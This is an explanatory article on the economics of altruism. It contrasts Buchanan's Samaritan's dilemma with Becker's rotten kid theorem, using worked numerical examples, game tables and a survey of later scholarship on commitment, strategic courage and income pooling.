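# The Samaritan's dilemma and the rotten kid theorem: how altruism changes other agents' incentives

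## What does it mean for an agent to be altruistic, and why would that change what others do?

In economics, an agent is altruistic if its choices take account of another agent's welfare as well as its own. The agent may be a person, a family, a charity or a welfare office. Much of the writing on altruism is about why altruists give and how much. A smaller body of theory is about how altruism changes what other people do, since people who know that someone cares about them and will act on it face different incentives from people who deal with strangers.

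Becker and Buchanan drew opposite conclusions about how altruism changes what others do. In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) argued that if one family member cares enough about the others to give to them, even the selfish members will act for the good of the whole family. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, Buchanan (1975) argued that a benefactor's readiness to help can lead the people she helps to do less for themselves. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, treats the two arguments as conflicting strategic advice to anyone who cares about others. Both arguments hold under their own assumptions, and seeing which assumptions matter requires a few definitions.

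### Payoffs and the altruism weight

An agent's payoff is a number for how well things go for that agent alone: what it consumes, how much free time it has, and so on. Its utility is the number that its choices maximise. For a selfish agent the two are the same. For an altruist they differ, and the simplest way to write the difference is:

benefactor's utility = own payoff + α × recipient's payoff

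The benefactor cares about the recipient and can help him. The recipient is selfish unless stated otherwise. The benefactor's utility is her own payoff plus α times the recipient's, where α is the altruism weight. At α = 0 she is selfish, at α = 1 she counts his payoff as much as her own, and at α = ½ she will give up one unit of her own payoff only if he gains at least two. Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, uses this weighted sum but calls the payoff "felicity". Dijkstra allows any utility function that rises with both payoffs, including the weighted sum.

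The formula describes choices and leaves out the feelings behind them, so guilt, sympathy and religious duty can all produce the same α, as Povey points out. This matters for reading Buchanan, who made no assumption about why his Samaritan helps, according to Dughera and Marciano (2022) in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*. Later authors added the altruism. The formula also assumes that the benefactor cares about the recipient's payoff rather than his utility. If two people cared about each other's utility, each one's utility would depend on the other's. Povey works through that loop and finds that each person still maximises a weighted sum of the two payoffs, scaled by a constant, so the simpler version loses little.

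The rest of the definitions use an invented example. A mother has $800 a week. Her grown son can work up to 60 hours a week at $20 an hour. Her payoff is the natural logarithm of what she spends, and his is the logarithm of what he spends plus the logarithm of the hours he keeps free. With a logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount, so an extra dollar is worth more to whoever has less. In this example α is 1, so she wants the two of them to spend equal amounts. If he earns $200, she gives him $300 and each spends $500. If he earns $400, she gives him $200 and each spends $600.

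Each extra dollar he earns therefore cuts her gift by 50 cents. A less generous mother, with α = ½, gives less to begin with and cuts her gift by about 67 cents for each extra dollar. Buchanan's worry starts from this weaker incentive to earn. Becker's hope rests on the same arithmetic, since a son who ends up with half of their combined money gains from any action that costs him $10 and brings his mother $50.

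### What exactly the benefactor cares about

The mother in this example cares about her son's welfare as he sees it, and is content to give him money. Many givers instead care about particular things the recipient consumes, which Becker called "merit" goods. For example, parents may want their money spent on schooling, and a passer-by may not want a beggar to spend it on drink. Such givers prefer tied help, which can be used for only one purpose.

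Earmarking a gift for a particular good often raises total spending on that good by less than the giver hopes. In Becker's example, the recipient spends 20 per cent of his resources on a good, and his spending on it grows twice as fast, in percentage terms, as those resources. A dollar earmarked for the good makes him a dollar richer, but he wants only 40 cents more of it in total, so he cuts his own spending on it by 60 cents. As long as he still buys some of the good himself, the earmarked dollar is worth the same to him as cash. The restriction affects him only when the gift exceeds the total he would have spent on the good had he received cash instead.

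A giver may also enjoy the act of giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, called this a "warm glow" and included it in a formal model of donations. In the notation above, it adds a third term to the benefactor's utility, which grows with the size of her own gift whatever the gift achieves. A giver moved only by warm glow has no reason to give more when the recipient is in greater need, so the recipient gains nothing by being needy. Becker had already made a similar point, that if giving enters utility simply as one more good the donor buys, donations need not fall when recipients grow richer. He thought the evidence went against this view, and cited a study of American giving between 1929 and 1966 in which higher incomes among recipients did reduce donations.

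Economists distinguish pure altruism from warm glow by how donors respond to other people's giving. If a dollar is taken from a pure altruist and given to the cause she supports, she will cut her own donation by a dollar, because she cares only about how much the cause receives. A donor who also feels warm glow will cut hers by less. Field studies found cuts far smaller than a dollar, which is why Andreoni's model, which combines both motives, became the standard one. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) reports a cleaner test, in which each participant was paired with one child whose home had suffered fire damage. The participant could pay for books for that child through the American Red Cross, and the experimenters were the only other donors. When the experimenters gave little, participants cut their own gifts by 97 cents for each dollar moved from them to the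 child. When the experimenters gave a lot, the cut was 82 cents. From these responses, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that the weight on warm glow was less than one-twentieth of the weight on altruism, and they classed nine per cent of participants as moved by warm glow alone.

They do not extend the result to every kind of charity, and the children in the experiment could not act on what they expected to receive. Still, to a pure altruist, a dollar the recipient earns is much like a dollar a third party gives him. A recipient could therefore get more help by earning less if his givers are the sort who cut back so sharply when a third party gives.

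### Who moves last, and which threats count

In committed giving, the benefactor fixes her help before the recipient acts and does not revise it. In discretionary giving, she decides on her help afterwards, based on what the recipient then needs.

When the mother gives at her discretion, the outcome can be predicted by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back. The mother moves last, and she will even out their spending whatever her son has earned. The son can foresee that if he works x hours, he will have half of $800 + $20x to spend, so each hour of work adds only $10 to his spending instead of $20. His best choice is therefore to work 10 hours, earning $200 and receiving $300 from her, whereas he would work 30 hours if he could not rely on her.

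Suppose she expects this and announces that he will get $133 a week and no more. If he believed her, he would work nearly 27 hours. But if he works 10 hours anyway, he has $333 and she has $667, and she now wants to give him another $167. Her threat is not credible, which in game theory means that she would not want to carry it out when the time came. Promises can fail in the same way. If she offers $300 as a reward for 30 hours of work, then once he has done the work he has earned $600, and she would rather give him $100. A son who anticipates what she will want to do later ignores both announcements. Only a gift that she cannot change later would affect how much he works.

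Real people do not always reason this far ahead. A standard test is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two sums or pass, which multiplies both sums. Selfish players who reason backward from the end of the game would take the money on the first move. Povey counts this among the games in which experimental subjects clearly depart from the selfish prediction, though they may do so out of regard for the other player as much as from short-sightedness.

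### First best and Pareto efficiency

One standard for judging outcomes is the first best, which is the outcome the benefactor would pick if she could choose everyone's actions, here the son's hours as well as her own gift. Another is Pareto efficiency, which means that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The first best is always Pareto efficient, because any change that helped one party and hurt nobody would also raise the benefactor's utility, so she would already have made it. But many efficient outcomes are worse for her than the first best.

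The figures for the mother and son, under four arrangements, are these:

| Arrangement | Hours he works | Gift | He spends | She spends | His payoff | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift possible | 30 | $0 | $600 | $800 | 9.80 | 16.48 |
| $300, fixed beforehand | 22.5 | $300 | $750 | $500 | 10.24 | 16.46 |
| She decides after he has worked | 10 | $300 | $500 | $500 | 10.13 | 16.34 |
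| $133, fixed beforehand (her first best) | 26.7 | $133 | $667 | $667 | 10.01 | 16.51 |

The outcome of discretionary giving is not Pareto efficient, because both mother and son would be better off if the same $300 were fixed beforehand. Judged by her own preferences, the mother would even do better if she could not give at all. The son prefers her discretion to her first best, a fixed gift of $133 (10.13 against 10.01), so he does not want to help her commit to it.

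None of this depends on family ties. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) found that the same kind of waste can arise between a social bureau and its client when one side free-rides on the other's concern for its welfare.

### Two reasons to work less

The table splits the fall in the son's hours, from 30 to 10, into two parts. A fixed gift of $300 a week takes him from 30 hours to 22.5, because he is richer and spends part of the gain on free time, as he would with a lottery prize of the same size. This is the income effect, the fall in effort that comes from being better off, regardless of how the giver would respond to effort. The strategic effect is the further drop from 22.5 hours to 10. The gift is still $300, but the son now knows that working more would bring him less help.

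Dijkstra's version of the problem has the same two parts in general form. Write x for the recipient's effort, y for the gift and U for his payoff. When the benefactor moves last, the gain to the recipient from a little more effort is

dU/dx = ∂U/∂x + (∂U/∂y) × (dy/dx)

The first term is what the recipient gains from effort with the gift held fixed. It shrinks as y grows because of the income effect: another dollar of wages is worth less to him when he is richer. The second term is what he loses because the gift responds to his effort. Dijkstra shows that dy/dx is negative at the effort level that would be best for both of them, so the recipient always puts in less effort than that. Under committed giving, dy/dx is zero and the second term vanishes.

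Only the strategic effect is wasteful. When the son works less because of the income effect, he values the extra free time more than the wages he gave up for it, and a mother who cares about his welfare as he sees it should be glad that he has it. Evidence that people work less once they receive help therefore doesn't by itself show that Buchanan was right, because people may also work less after winning the lottery. A proper test has to hold the size of the help roughly constant and vary whether it shrinks as the recipient does more for himself.

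Both effects differ from moral hazard, the carelessness that an insurance contract can encourage. Becker did observe that a family head who cares about the others in effect insures them, since she gives more to whichever member meets with disaster. But ordinary moral hazard arises because the insurer cannot see what the policyholder does. If it could see him leave his car unlocked, it would require locked doors in the contract and refuse the claim. The mother can see every hour her son works, but once he is short of money she still wants to pay. A deductible, the first part of a loss that the policyholder has to bear himself, works for an insurer because the insurer is willing to enforce it, while the mother would waive it.

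The two problems can occur together. In *Family altruism and incentives*, Gatti studies parents who cannot tell how much of a child's low income is due to bad luck and how much to low effort, so they must weigh protecting the child against weakening his incentive to work. Gatti finds that parents who could credibly commit to a pattern of transfers would choose to offset less of a bad outcome than the standard model of the altruistic family predicts.

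## How does Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma work?

Buchanan built his essay around two games. In each, a benefactor, whom he calls the Samaritan, chooses whether to help, and a recipient, whom he calls a parasite, chooses whether to work. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference, so a 4 doesn't mean an outcome is twice as good as a 2, and adding the two players' numbers together is meaningless.

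### The active dilemma

In the active version, the benefactor wants to help whatever the recipient does. The first number in each cell is the benefactor's ranking and the second is the recipient's.

| | He works | He does not work |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| She does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the recipient works, the Samaritan gets a payoff of 4 from helping and 2 from refusing. If he does not work, she gets 3 from helping and 1 from refusing. She does better by helping in both cases, so helping is her dominant strategy. The recipient can predict that she will help whatever he does, so he compares his payoff from working (3) with his payoff from not working (4) and does not work. This outcome is the best one for him and the second best for her.

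Moving first would not improve her outcome. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan’s dilemma*, works through the game with each player moving first, and the outcome is the same both times. If she moves first and refuses to help, he goes to work, but she gets 2 instead of the 3 she could have had by helping. She needs a conditional policy of helping if he works and giving nothing if he does not. Facing that policy, he would compare 3 with 1 and go to work, and she would get 4. But if he stayed idle anyway, she would have to choose 1 over 3 to carry out her threat. Her threat fails for the same reason as the mother's threat to give her son $133 and no more.

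The recipient's ranking matters as much as the Samaritan's. He prefers idleness once he has help, but Sescon argues that this depends on the kind of help. In one example, a farming household works four hours a day on a small plot and still goes short of food. If a donor sends more food than the household lacks, it may cut its work to two hours. If the household has spare land and the donor provides a tractor and training, it may work eight hours. Without spare land, the household might rent out the tractor and work less. When help makes work worth more, the recipient's 3 and 4 can switch places, and then both players like the same outcome best. Sescon sorts the two players' possible strategies into twelve cases and finds the dilemma in only two, which are Buchanan's own games.

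### The passive dilemma

In the passive version the recipient ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but the benefactor would now rather not have to help at all.

| | He works | He does not work |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| She does not help | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

She prefers not to help if he works (4 against 3), but to help if he does not (2 against 1). Helping is no longer always her best choice, so she has no dominant strategy. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, he works and she gives nothing, and in the other, he does not work and she supports him. She prefers the first and he prefers the second.

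Sescon compares this to the hawk-dove game, the standard model of a conflict in which each side wants the other to back down and both suffer if neither does. The benefactor's position resembles a ransom situation, because her conscience will trouble her if she lets him come to serious harm, and he can expose himself to that harm. Here, unlike in the active game, moving first is valuable. If she could refuse irrevocably before he chose, he would work and she would get her 4. If he stops working first, she pays. Committing first is easier for him, because she can see that he is out of work and hungry, while he has only her word that she will refuse later.

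### Strategic courage

Calculating how much doubt would change the recipient's mind requires payoffs, not just rankings. Suppose, with invented numbers that follow Buchanan's order, that the recipient gets 10 if he has help without working, 8 if he works and has help, 4 if he works without help, and 0 if he has neither. Suppose also that he is sure of help if he works, but thinks the benefactor might refuse if he does not. Working is then worth 8 to him, and not working is worth 10 times the chance of help, so he will work if he thinks the chance of a refusal is above one in five. The benefactor would not have to refuse often as long as he believed that she might, but anyone who knows her ranking knows she will not refuse.

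In a single encounter she can do nothing about this, because by the time she refuses he has already chosen. If they meet repeatedly, turning him away today may make him believe that she could do it again, and so lead him to work tomorrow. Buchanan calls the willingness to refuse "strategic courage". It takes courage because refusing hurts her as well. In the active game, she has to accept a payoff of 1 when she could have 3. Marciano (2021), in *Buchanan’s Samaritan’s Dilemma*, an article for the website ProMarket, explains that she loses out because she has to watch the recipient go hungry and her wish to help goes unmet.

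Buchanan saw two ways for her to bear the pain of refusing. She could weigh it against the later benefit of dealing with someone who works. Or she could follow what he called an ethic of personal responsibility, and help only people who make an effort, because she believes that is right even when it is painful. If she is known to follow the ethic, the recipient can predict her refusal, so being predictable now works in her favour. A benefactor who weighs costs and benefits lacks this advantage, because she may decide differently when the hungry man is at her door, and he knows it. Buchanan doubted that many people could still manage either approach, because he thought they had become "soft" and compared costs and benefits over too short a period.

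Schmidtchen (2002), in *To Help or Not to Help*, doubted that refusals in a repeated game could work at all. The paper treats the dilemma as a problem of time inconsistency, in which the Samaritan's threat to refuse is not credible. Schmidtchen considered punishing the recipient in a repeated game, turning the game into a single sequence of moves, and handing the decision to an agent, and found that only the last remedy worked.

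The objection to punishment is strongest when both players know which encounter will be the last. In that encounter, the Samaritan has no future behaviour to influence, so she helps, and the recipient does not work. By backward induction, refusing help in any earlier encounter would achieve nothing either. This argument assumes that both players are rational, that each knows the other is, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. Koboldt (1995), in *Rational Samaritans, Strategic Moves, and Rule-Governed Behavior*, examined what this assumption implies for the dilemma. If nobody knows when the encounters will end and both players are patient, the standard theory of repeated games supports Buchanan's argument better. It allows an equilibrium in which he works and she helps, because she would refuse to help if he stopped working. But it also allows one in which he never works and she always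 helps, so repetition makes it possible for strategic courage to work but doesn't guarantee it.

Buchanan himself suggested delegation. An agent instructed to help only those who work does not feel the benefactor's distress, so he can refuse help when she could not, provided that she cannot overrule him. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, present Buchanan as offering two remedies, the ethic of responsibility and institutions that keep people from being personally involved in welfare. Their article appeared in The Independent Review's symposium for the essay's fiftieth anniversary, and the journal's summary of the symposium calls for the ethic, strategic courage and institutional restraints together. On Schmidtchen's argument, most of the effect would have to come from the restraints. But somebody has to adopt them, and that may take conviction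 too. Skarbek (2016), in *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma*, describes a private association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, and whose shared ethical values led it to adopt rules of this kind.

### The problems Buchanan had in mind

Buchanan was already using the phrase in September 1970, in a paper on higher education for a Munich meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, an international association of free-market thinkers. He had spent the 1968–69 academic year at the University of California, Los Angeles, during the student protests, and the paper's tone is angry. He argued that growing wealth had given students a "parasitic option": they could live at other people's expense, contribute nothing, and even burn down college buildings without losing their support. The taxpayer was the benefactor, and Buchanan complained that neither ordinary citizens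 nor their politicians had the courage to cut off the money.

The 1975 essay makes a much broader claim, that a range of social problems share one underlying cause. Buchanan suggests that people in Western societies may be "simply too compassionate" for their own good, and no longer able to make the choices that would protect them from exploitation, intentional or not. He offers rising affluence as one explanation among many.

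This gloom was fairly new, but Marciano (2023), in *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma*, argues that Buchanan's earlier account of cooperation over public goods already led to situations like the Samaritan's dilemma, and that he did not take them seriously until the end of the 1960s. Someone who pays for a public good, such as a flood wall, may want to exclude neighbours who contribute nothing, but she tolerates them if excluding them would cost more than she would gain. Buchanan analysed property rights in the same way. An owner who loses less from theft than she would spend on catching the thief does not pursue him, so he has no reason to stop.

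The owner in that example doesn't have to care about the thief. She tolerates him because punishing him is worse for her than putting up with him, which is enough to produce the same lopsided result. This is one reason Buchanan could leave his Samaritan's motives unspecified.

### What altruism adds to the tables

Dughera and Marciano (2023), in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, put altruism into Buchanan's game explicitly and found that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma. They had to add a second parameter for the benefactor's displeasure at helping someone who does not reciprocate.

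In the active version of Buchanan's dilemma, the Samaritan must care about something besides the recipient's welfare. When she helps, the recipient would rather not work, and she gives up the same amount whether he works or not. If altruism were her only motive, she would therefore prefer that he not work. But Buchanan gives her a payoff of 4 if he works and 3 if he does not.

To see how the two motives interact, take the invented payoffs from before, and suppose that helping costs the benefactor 3. Let d be her displeasure at helping someone who does not work. Her utility is then:

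- if she helps and he works: 8α − 3
- if she helps and he does not work: 10α − 3 − d
- if she does not help and he works: 4α
- if she does not help and he does not work: 0

Here are the results for two altruism weights, with and without the displeasure:

| | α = 0.6, d = 0 | α = 0.6, d = 2.5 | α = 1, d = 0 | α = 1, d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She helps, he works | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5 | 5 |
| She helps, he does not work | 3 | 0.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
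| No help, he works | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| No help, he does not work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When d is zero, the benefactor and the recipient both like it best when she helps and he does not work, so there is no dilemma. When d is 2.5, her ranking matches Buchanan's passive table at α = 0.6 and his active table at α = 1. In this example, the active Samaritan is a more altruistic version of the passive one. The dividing line is α = 0.75, above which she wants to help the recipient even if he is already working.

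The dilemma arises only if the benefactor's displeasure, d, is neither too weak nor too strong. At α = 1, a benefactor with d below 2 does not, on balance, mind the recipient's idleness. If d is above 7, she would rather refuse an idle recipient than help him, and he works because he can foresee this. Between 2 and 7, she resents helping him but does so anyway. Buchanan's ethic of responsibility amounts to raising d above the upper limit.

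The same numbers support his remark about affluence. With d at 2.5, the benefactor helps an idle man if α is above 0.55. If she grows richer but no kinder, the same help is a smaller sacrifice for her. With d at 1, she helps him if α is above 0.35.

Dughera and Marciano also find that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. In the example, suppose that a single refusal would persuade the recipient to work from then on. At α = 0.6, refusing leaves the benefactor worse off by 0.5 once, and she gains 1.9 each time he later works without her help, so one further encounter more than makes up the loss. At α = 1, she loses 4.5 by refusing. She would still want to help him once he works, and she gains only 0.5 each time, so she needs more than nine further encounters to come out ahead. Greater altruism makes refusing more painful and his idleness less annoying, so the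 benefactors who most need strategic courage have the least reason to show it.

In their analysis the dilemma is also evolutionarily stable, which means roughly that once these behaviors are common, a few people who act differently do worse and their behavior does not spread. In the active table, a benefactor who starts refusing help when recipients do not work gets 1 instead of 3, and a recipient who starts working when benefactors always help gets 3 instead of 4. This fits Buchanan's fear that societies would get stuck in this pattern.

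Marciano's ProMarket article gives a harsher reading of Buchanan's benefactor, in which she gets no warm glow from giving, takes no pleasure in the recipient's gains, and helps only to change what he does. That would explain why she minds when he does not work. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of the active table, where she ranks helping a man who already works (4) well above leaving him alone (2). If she cared only about getting him to work, she would have no reason to help him once he was working. The active table makes more sense if she has both motives, as in the model with two parameters.

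### Is the outcome efficient?

Marciano (2022), in *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective*, goes further and argues that there may be no dilemma. Once the Samaritan is altruistic enough, the game settles at the outcome Buchanan complained about, which is Pareto efficient. Both players are satisfied and each needs the other, which explains the title.

Whether this resolves the dilemma depends on what efficiency is supposed to show. In Buchanan's own active table, which has no altruism written into it, the recipient gets his best outcome at 3, 4, so any change would hurt him. That makes the outcome Pareto efficient, as is any outcome that one player prefers to every alternative, even if that player is a thief who keeps everything he steals. The passive outcome in which the benefactor supports the recipient is efficient for the same reason. The result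 is the same whether we use utilities or own payoffs. In the invented example, helping an idle man leaves the benefactor with an own payoff of −3 and the recipient with 10, and no other cell is better for one of them without being worse for the other.

The claim that she is satisfied, by contrast, does depend on whose payoffs we count. Her own payoff of −3 is the worst she can get, but at α = 1 and with no displeasure, this outcome gives her the highest utility. Similarly, Dughera and Marciano (2020) find in an earlier paper, *Altruism, predation and the Samaritan's dilemma*, that "exploited" Samaritans have higher subjective well-being than players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the game in which two selfish players both fail to cooperate although both would gain if they did. If the benefactor cares that much, it seems wrong to say she is being cheated. But her utility also includes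 the displeasure that makes the situation a dilemma. At d = 2.5 the outcome is still efficient, but she still wishes that he would work.

Buchanan objected that one person carries the burden while the other does nothing. His complaint was never about efficiency, as Marciano points out in the ProMarket article. The arrangement is just as unequal when the benefactor is content with it.

The small size of the table is another reason the outcome is efficient. Each player has only two choices, so there are just three other outcomes to compare with the one they reach. The mother and son could choose any gift and any number of hours, and her discretion was wasteful because both would have gained if she had fixed the same gift beforehand. A two-by-two table leaves out such alternatives, so an outcome can be efficient within it but wasteful when more options are available.

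Marciano adds that the result holds only while the players accept the existing rules, whether those are their own ethical rules or the form of the game. They could avoid the outcome by taking what Buchanan called a constitutional perspective, which means choosing the rules before they play. Buchanan hoped that people would adopt such rules unanimously. That is difficult because the outcome is efficient, so changing it would leave someone worse off. A recipient who already gets 4 would vote against any rule that gave him 3. Unanimity is therefore likely only if people agree on the rule before they know who will need help and who will be asked to give it.

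## How can one altruist make selfish people act for the common good?

Becker's benefactor only has to be generous and rich enough to give money to everyone in the group, without needing strategic courage or a constitution. If she does give to everyone, Becker argued, even a child who cares about nobody else will turn down a chance to enrich himself that would cost the others more than he gained. Becker called this the rotten kid theorem, a name that came from the family of the economist Robert Barro.

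Economists had rarely modeled children as making decisions. Bergstrom (2000) remarks that most of their work on the family rests on theory that would apply equally well to the demand for pets and pet food. In Becker's model, however, children make their own choices, and their interests differ from their parents'.

### One budget for the whole family

Becker defines the head of a family as whichever member gives spending money to all the others because she cares about their welfare. Suppose she has an income of 90 and her two grown children, A and B, have 15 each. She wants all three to have the same amount to spend, so she gives each child 25, which leaves everyone with 40.

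Becker starts with the altruist's budget. She can give up a dollar of her own spending so that the rest of the family can spend a dollar more, and each dollar they earn is one she need not give them. She is therefore dividing the family's whole income of 120, although only 90 of it is hers.

How income is split among the members therefore doesn't affect what anyone consumes. If 10 of her income went to A instead, she would cut A's gift from 25 to 15 and everyone would still spend 40. Economists call this income pooling. Becker, drawing on Barro, applied it to government debt. If the state borrows to pay today's parents and taxes their children later, parents who were already going to leave bequests will leave bigger ones, and neither generation's consumption will change. In *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, Pollak (2002) judges that the evidence from married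 couples goes against pooling.

Pooling also spreads losses. If B's income of 15 disappears, the family has 105 left and each member spends 35, so B is only 5 worse off. In a family of thirty with equal shares, B would lose half a unit. Becker thought this helped explain how extended families can help their members where insurance is expensive or unavailable.

The benefactor's own conduct changes too. She will turn down a better job in another city if moving would cost the others more than it would bring her. Becker applies the same reasoning to comfort. He argues that the head of a family will read in bed only if the reading is worth more to the head than the lost sleep is to the spouse, and that the spouse gains as well because the head more than makes up for the lost sleep by giving extra.

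Becker finally considers a selfish family member who can take an action that lowers his own income by b and raises another member's by c. If c equals b, family income is unchanged and so is everyone's consumption. If c is greater than b, family income rises, and the benefactor will give the selfish member enough to leave him better off than before.

Suppose A can give up 5 to raise B's income by 11. The family's total income rises from 120 to 126, so each member spends 42 instead of 40. A's gift goes up from 25 to 32, which more than covers the 5 he gave up, while B's gift falls to 16. A would also lose by harming B. If he could gain 5 by costing B 11, the total would fall to 114 and he would end up with 38 instead of 40. Becker concluded that a family needs only one member with enough love to lead the rest to act as if they had it too.

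The incentive favors the common good, but it can be weak. A's sacrifice makes the family 6 richer, and he gets only 2 of that. In a family of thirty, he would get 0.2.

### The proof

In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) presents the argument as a two-stage game. First, the family members choose their actions, which determine their incomes. Then the benefactor hands out gifts. The benefactor is member 0 and the recipients are members 1 to n. In the notation used here, a stands for everyone's actions together and mᵢ(a) for member i's income, which may depend on what the others do. The family's total income is m(a).

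The proof assumes that there is only one consumption good and that a recipient's utility is the amount of it he consumes, xᵢ. This gives the family transferable utility, meaning that moving a dollar from one recipient to another lowers the first one's utility by as much as it raises the second's. The son in the earlier example does not fit this assumption because he also valued his free hours. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, found exactly how far the assumption can be loosened.

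The next assumption is that the benefactor moves last. Once she knows the incomes, she chooses everyone's consumption to maximise her own utility, u(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), which rises with each member's consumption. Her budget is

x₀ + x₁ + … + xₙ = m(a)

She can add to a recipient's income but cannot take from it, so her choice must also satisfy xᵢ ≥ mᵢ(a) for each recipient. The proof assumes that she wants to give every recipient something, whatever actions they have chosen. These limits then never restrict her, and the actions affect her choice only through total family income, m(a). Recipient i therefore consumes xᵢ(m(a)) and receives a gift of xᵢ(m(a)) − mᵢ(a).

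The last assumption is that each person's consumption rises with family income. A recipient who wants to maximise his own consumption, xᵢ(m(a)), therefore picks the action that maximises family income, m(a). In the three-person example, xᵢ(m(a)) is m(a)/3. If the assumption failed, a benefactor who became richer might spend more on herself and less on A, and A would then prefer a poorer family.

The benefactor achieves her first best, since family income is as high as it can be and she divides it as she likes. Becker insisted that she does this without controlling anyone. Even if she could dictate every member's consumption, she would choose the same amounts.

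Becker was slow to spell out these conditions. Pollak points out that his formal statement of the theorem in *A Treatise on the Family* gives a conclusion but no assumptions, and Dijkstra notes that Becker's early papers do not discuss who moves first. In the 1991 edition, Becker listed his main assumptions: all goods can be bought and sold, there is a single period, parents give to their children, and parents choose after their children do. Pollak finds the list so restrictive that he doubts the theorem's relevance.

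### Why the benefactor does not have to punish anyone

In *The Economics of Altruism*, Friedman explains that the benefactor responds to how much A and B each have, whatever the cause. Raising A's gift from 25 to 32 is therefore not a reward for good behaviour, though it looks like one, and a cut after bad behaviour would not be a punishment. The benefactor does not need to know that A did anything. If bad weather had cost A 5 and brought B 11, she would have given them the same 32 and 16.

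Becker's benefactor avoids the Samaritan's problem of an empty threat because she wants to give A less after he has harmed the family. She therefore doesn't need to threaten him.

Friedman's example is a boy who would enjoy kicking his little sister. Say the kick is worth $3 to him and she would pay $5 to avoid it. Their parent may never see the kick, but will notice that he is a little happier and she is much less happy, and will spend more on her and less on him. He loses more than the kick was worth to him. The example works only if the parent can judge how happy each child is and if everyone's pleasure and pain convert into money at a fixed rate.

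The mother does need to know her children's incomes. If A could hide 9 of his, she would think the family had 111 and leave each of them with 37. A would then have 46 to spend, at the expense of his mother and B.

### When the giving stops

Now suppose the incomes are 45 for the benefactor, 15 for A and 60 for B. The total is still 120, but B already has more than the benefactor would choose for B, and she cannot take any of it away. She gives A 15, so she and A have 30 each. If A gives up 5 to bring B 11, she and A have only 55 to share, which leaves A with 27.5. A therefore refuses, although the family would gain as much as before.

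| Incomes of benefactor, A and B | Gift to A | Gift to B | Benefactor spends | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 15, 15 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 90, 10, 26 (after A's sacrifice) | 32 | 16 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 45, 15, 60 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 45, 10, 71 (after A's sacrifice) | 17.5 | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 71 |

In the first case, the benefactor sees that B needs less, so she reduces her gift to B and gives the difference to A. In the second case, B gets no gift that she could reduce, so B keeps the whole 11. She would like to give B a negative amount but can't give less than zero, which economists call a corner solution. Dictatorial power would make a difference here, unlike in the active giving range, because she would use it to take 20 from B.

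A still has a reason to help the benefactor herself. If he could give up 5 to bring her 11, the two of them would have 66 to share and he would end up with 33. The theorem still holds among people connected by gifts, even indirectly. Becker notes that it is enough for a grandmother to give to her daughter and the daughter to give to her own son.

A and B could also bargain. If B pays A 8 to make the sacrifice, A ends up with 31.5 and B with 63, and both are better off than if A had refused. Bargaining is the usual remedy in economics when one person's action affects another. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain at negligible cost will agree on side payments that lead to an efficient outcome. Becker claimed that a head of family makes such payments "automatically", without bargaining, but in the corner the family has to bargain.

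Giving can also stop because of what a recipient does. Go back to the first case, where A gets a gift of 25, and suppose he can take 60 from the benefactor in a way that costs her 70. He then has 75 of his own. She stops giving to him and shares the remaining 35 with B, but A still has far more than the 40 he had before. The most she can withhold is the gift, so any selfish act worth more than 25 to A leaves him better off, however much it costs the others. The proof therefore requires her to want to give to every recipient after every action they could take, including those they never choose.

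In his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), Becker described a common case where giving falls to zero. Parents who plan to leave a bequest can pay for any schooling that yields more than their savings would, and recover the cost by leaving less. Many parents, even in rich countries, plan to leave nothing, so they have no bequest to reduce and spend too little on their children's education. Both sides would gain if the parents paid more now and the children supported them later. By then Becker said the theorem held "under some conditions", and he admitted that he and other economists had relied too heavily on altruism to explain why family members' interests coincide.

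### Charity as a family

Becker extended the theorem beyond relatives. He called a charitable person and everyone she gives to a synthetic "family", and held that all his results, including income pooling, apply to it. Such a group, like a real family, partly insures its members, so Becker presumed that the growth of commercial insurance and government transfers over the previous hundred years had discouraged charity.

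His theory also predicts that donations rise faster than the donor's income. If the benefactor's income rises by 10 per cent, from 90 to 99, each person spends 43 and each gift rises by 12 per cent, from 25 to 28. Becker cited estimates from American tax data for 1962 in which a 1 per cent rise in income went with a 1.3 per cent rise in giving in the lowest income group and a 3.1 per cent rise among people earning $100,000 to $200,000. These estimates fit the theory, but they would also fit if donors treated giving as a luxury. They cover only givers, so they don't test the surprising part of the theorem, which is about recipients.

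Becker and Buchanan contradict each other about how recipients behave. Both consider a benefactor who supports someone capable of earning more. Buchanan's recipient does not work, while Becker's tries to maximise the income of the whole synthetic family, including the donor's. If A, whose income is 15, takes a job that pays another 30, the family's total income rises to 150 and he spends 50 instead of 40. His gift from the donor falls by 20, but he takes the job because he still has 10 more to spend.

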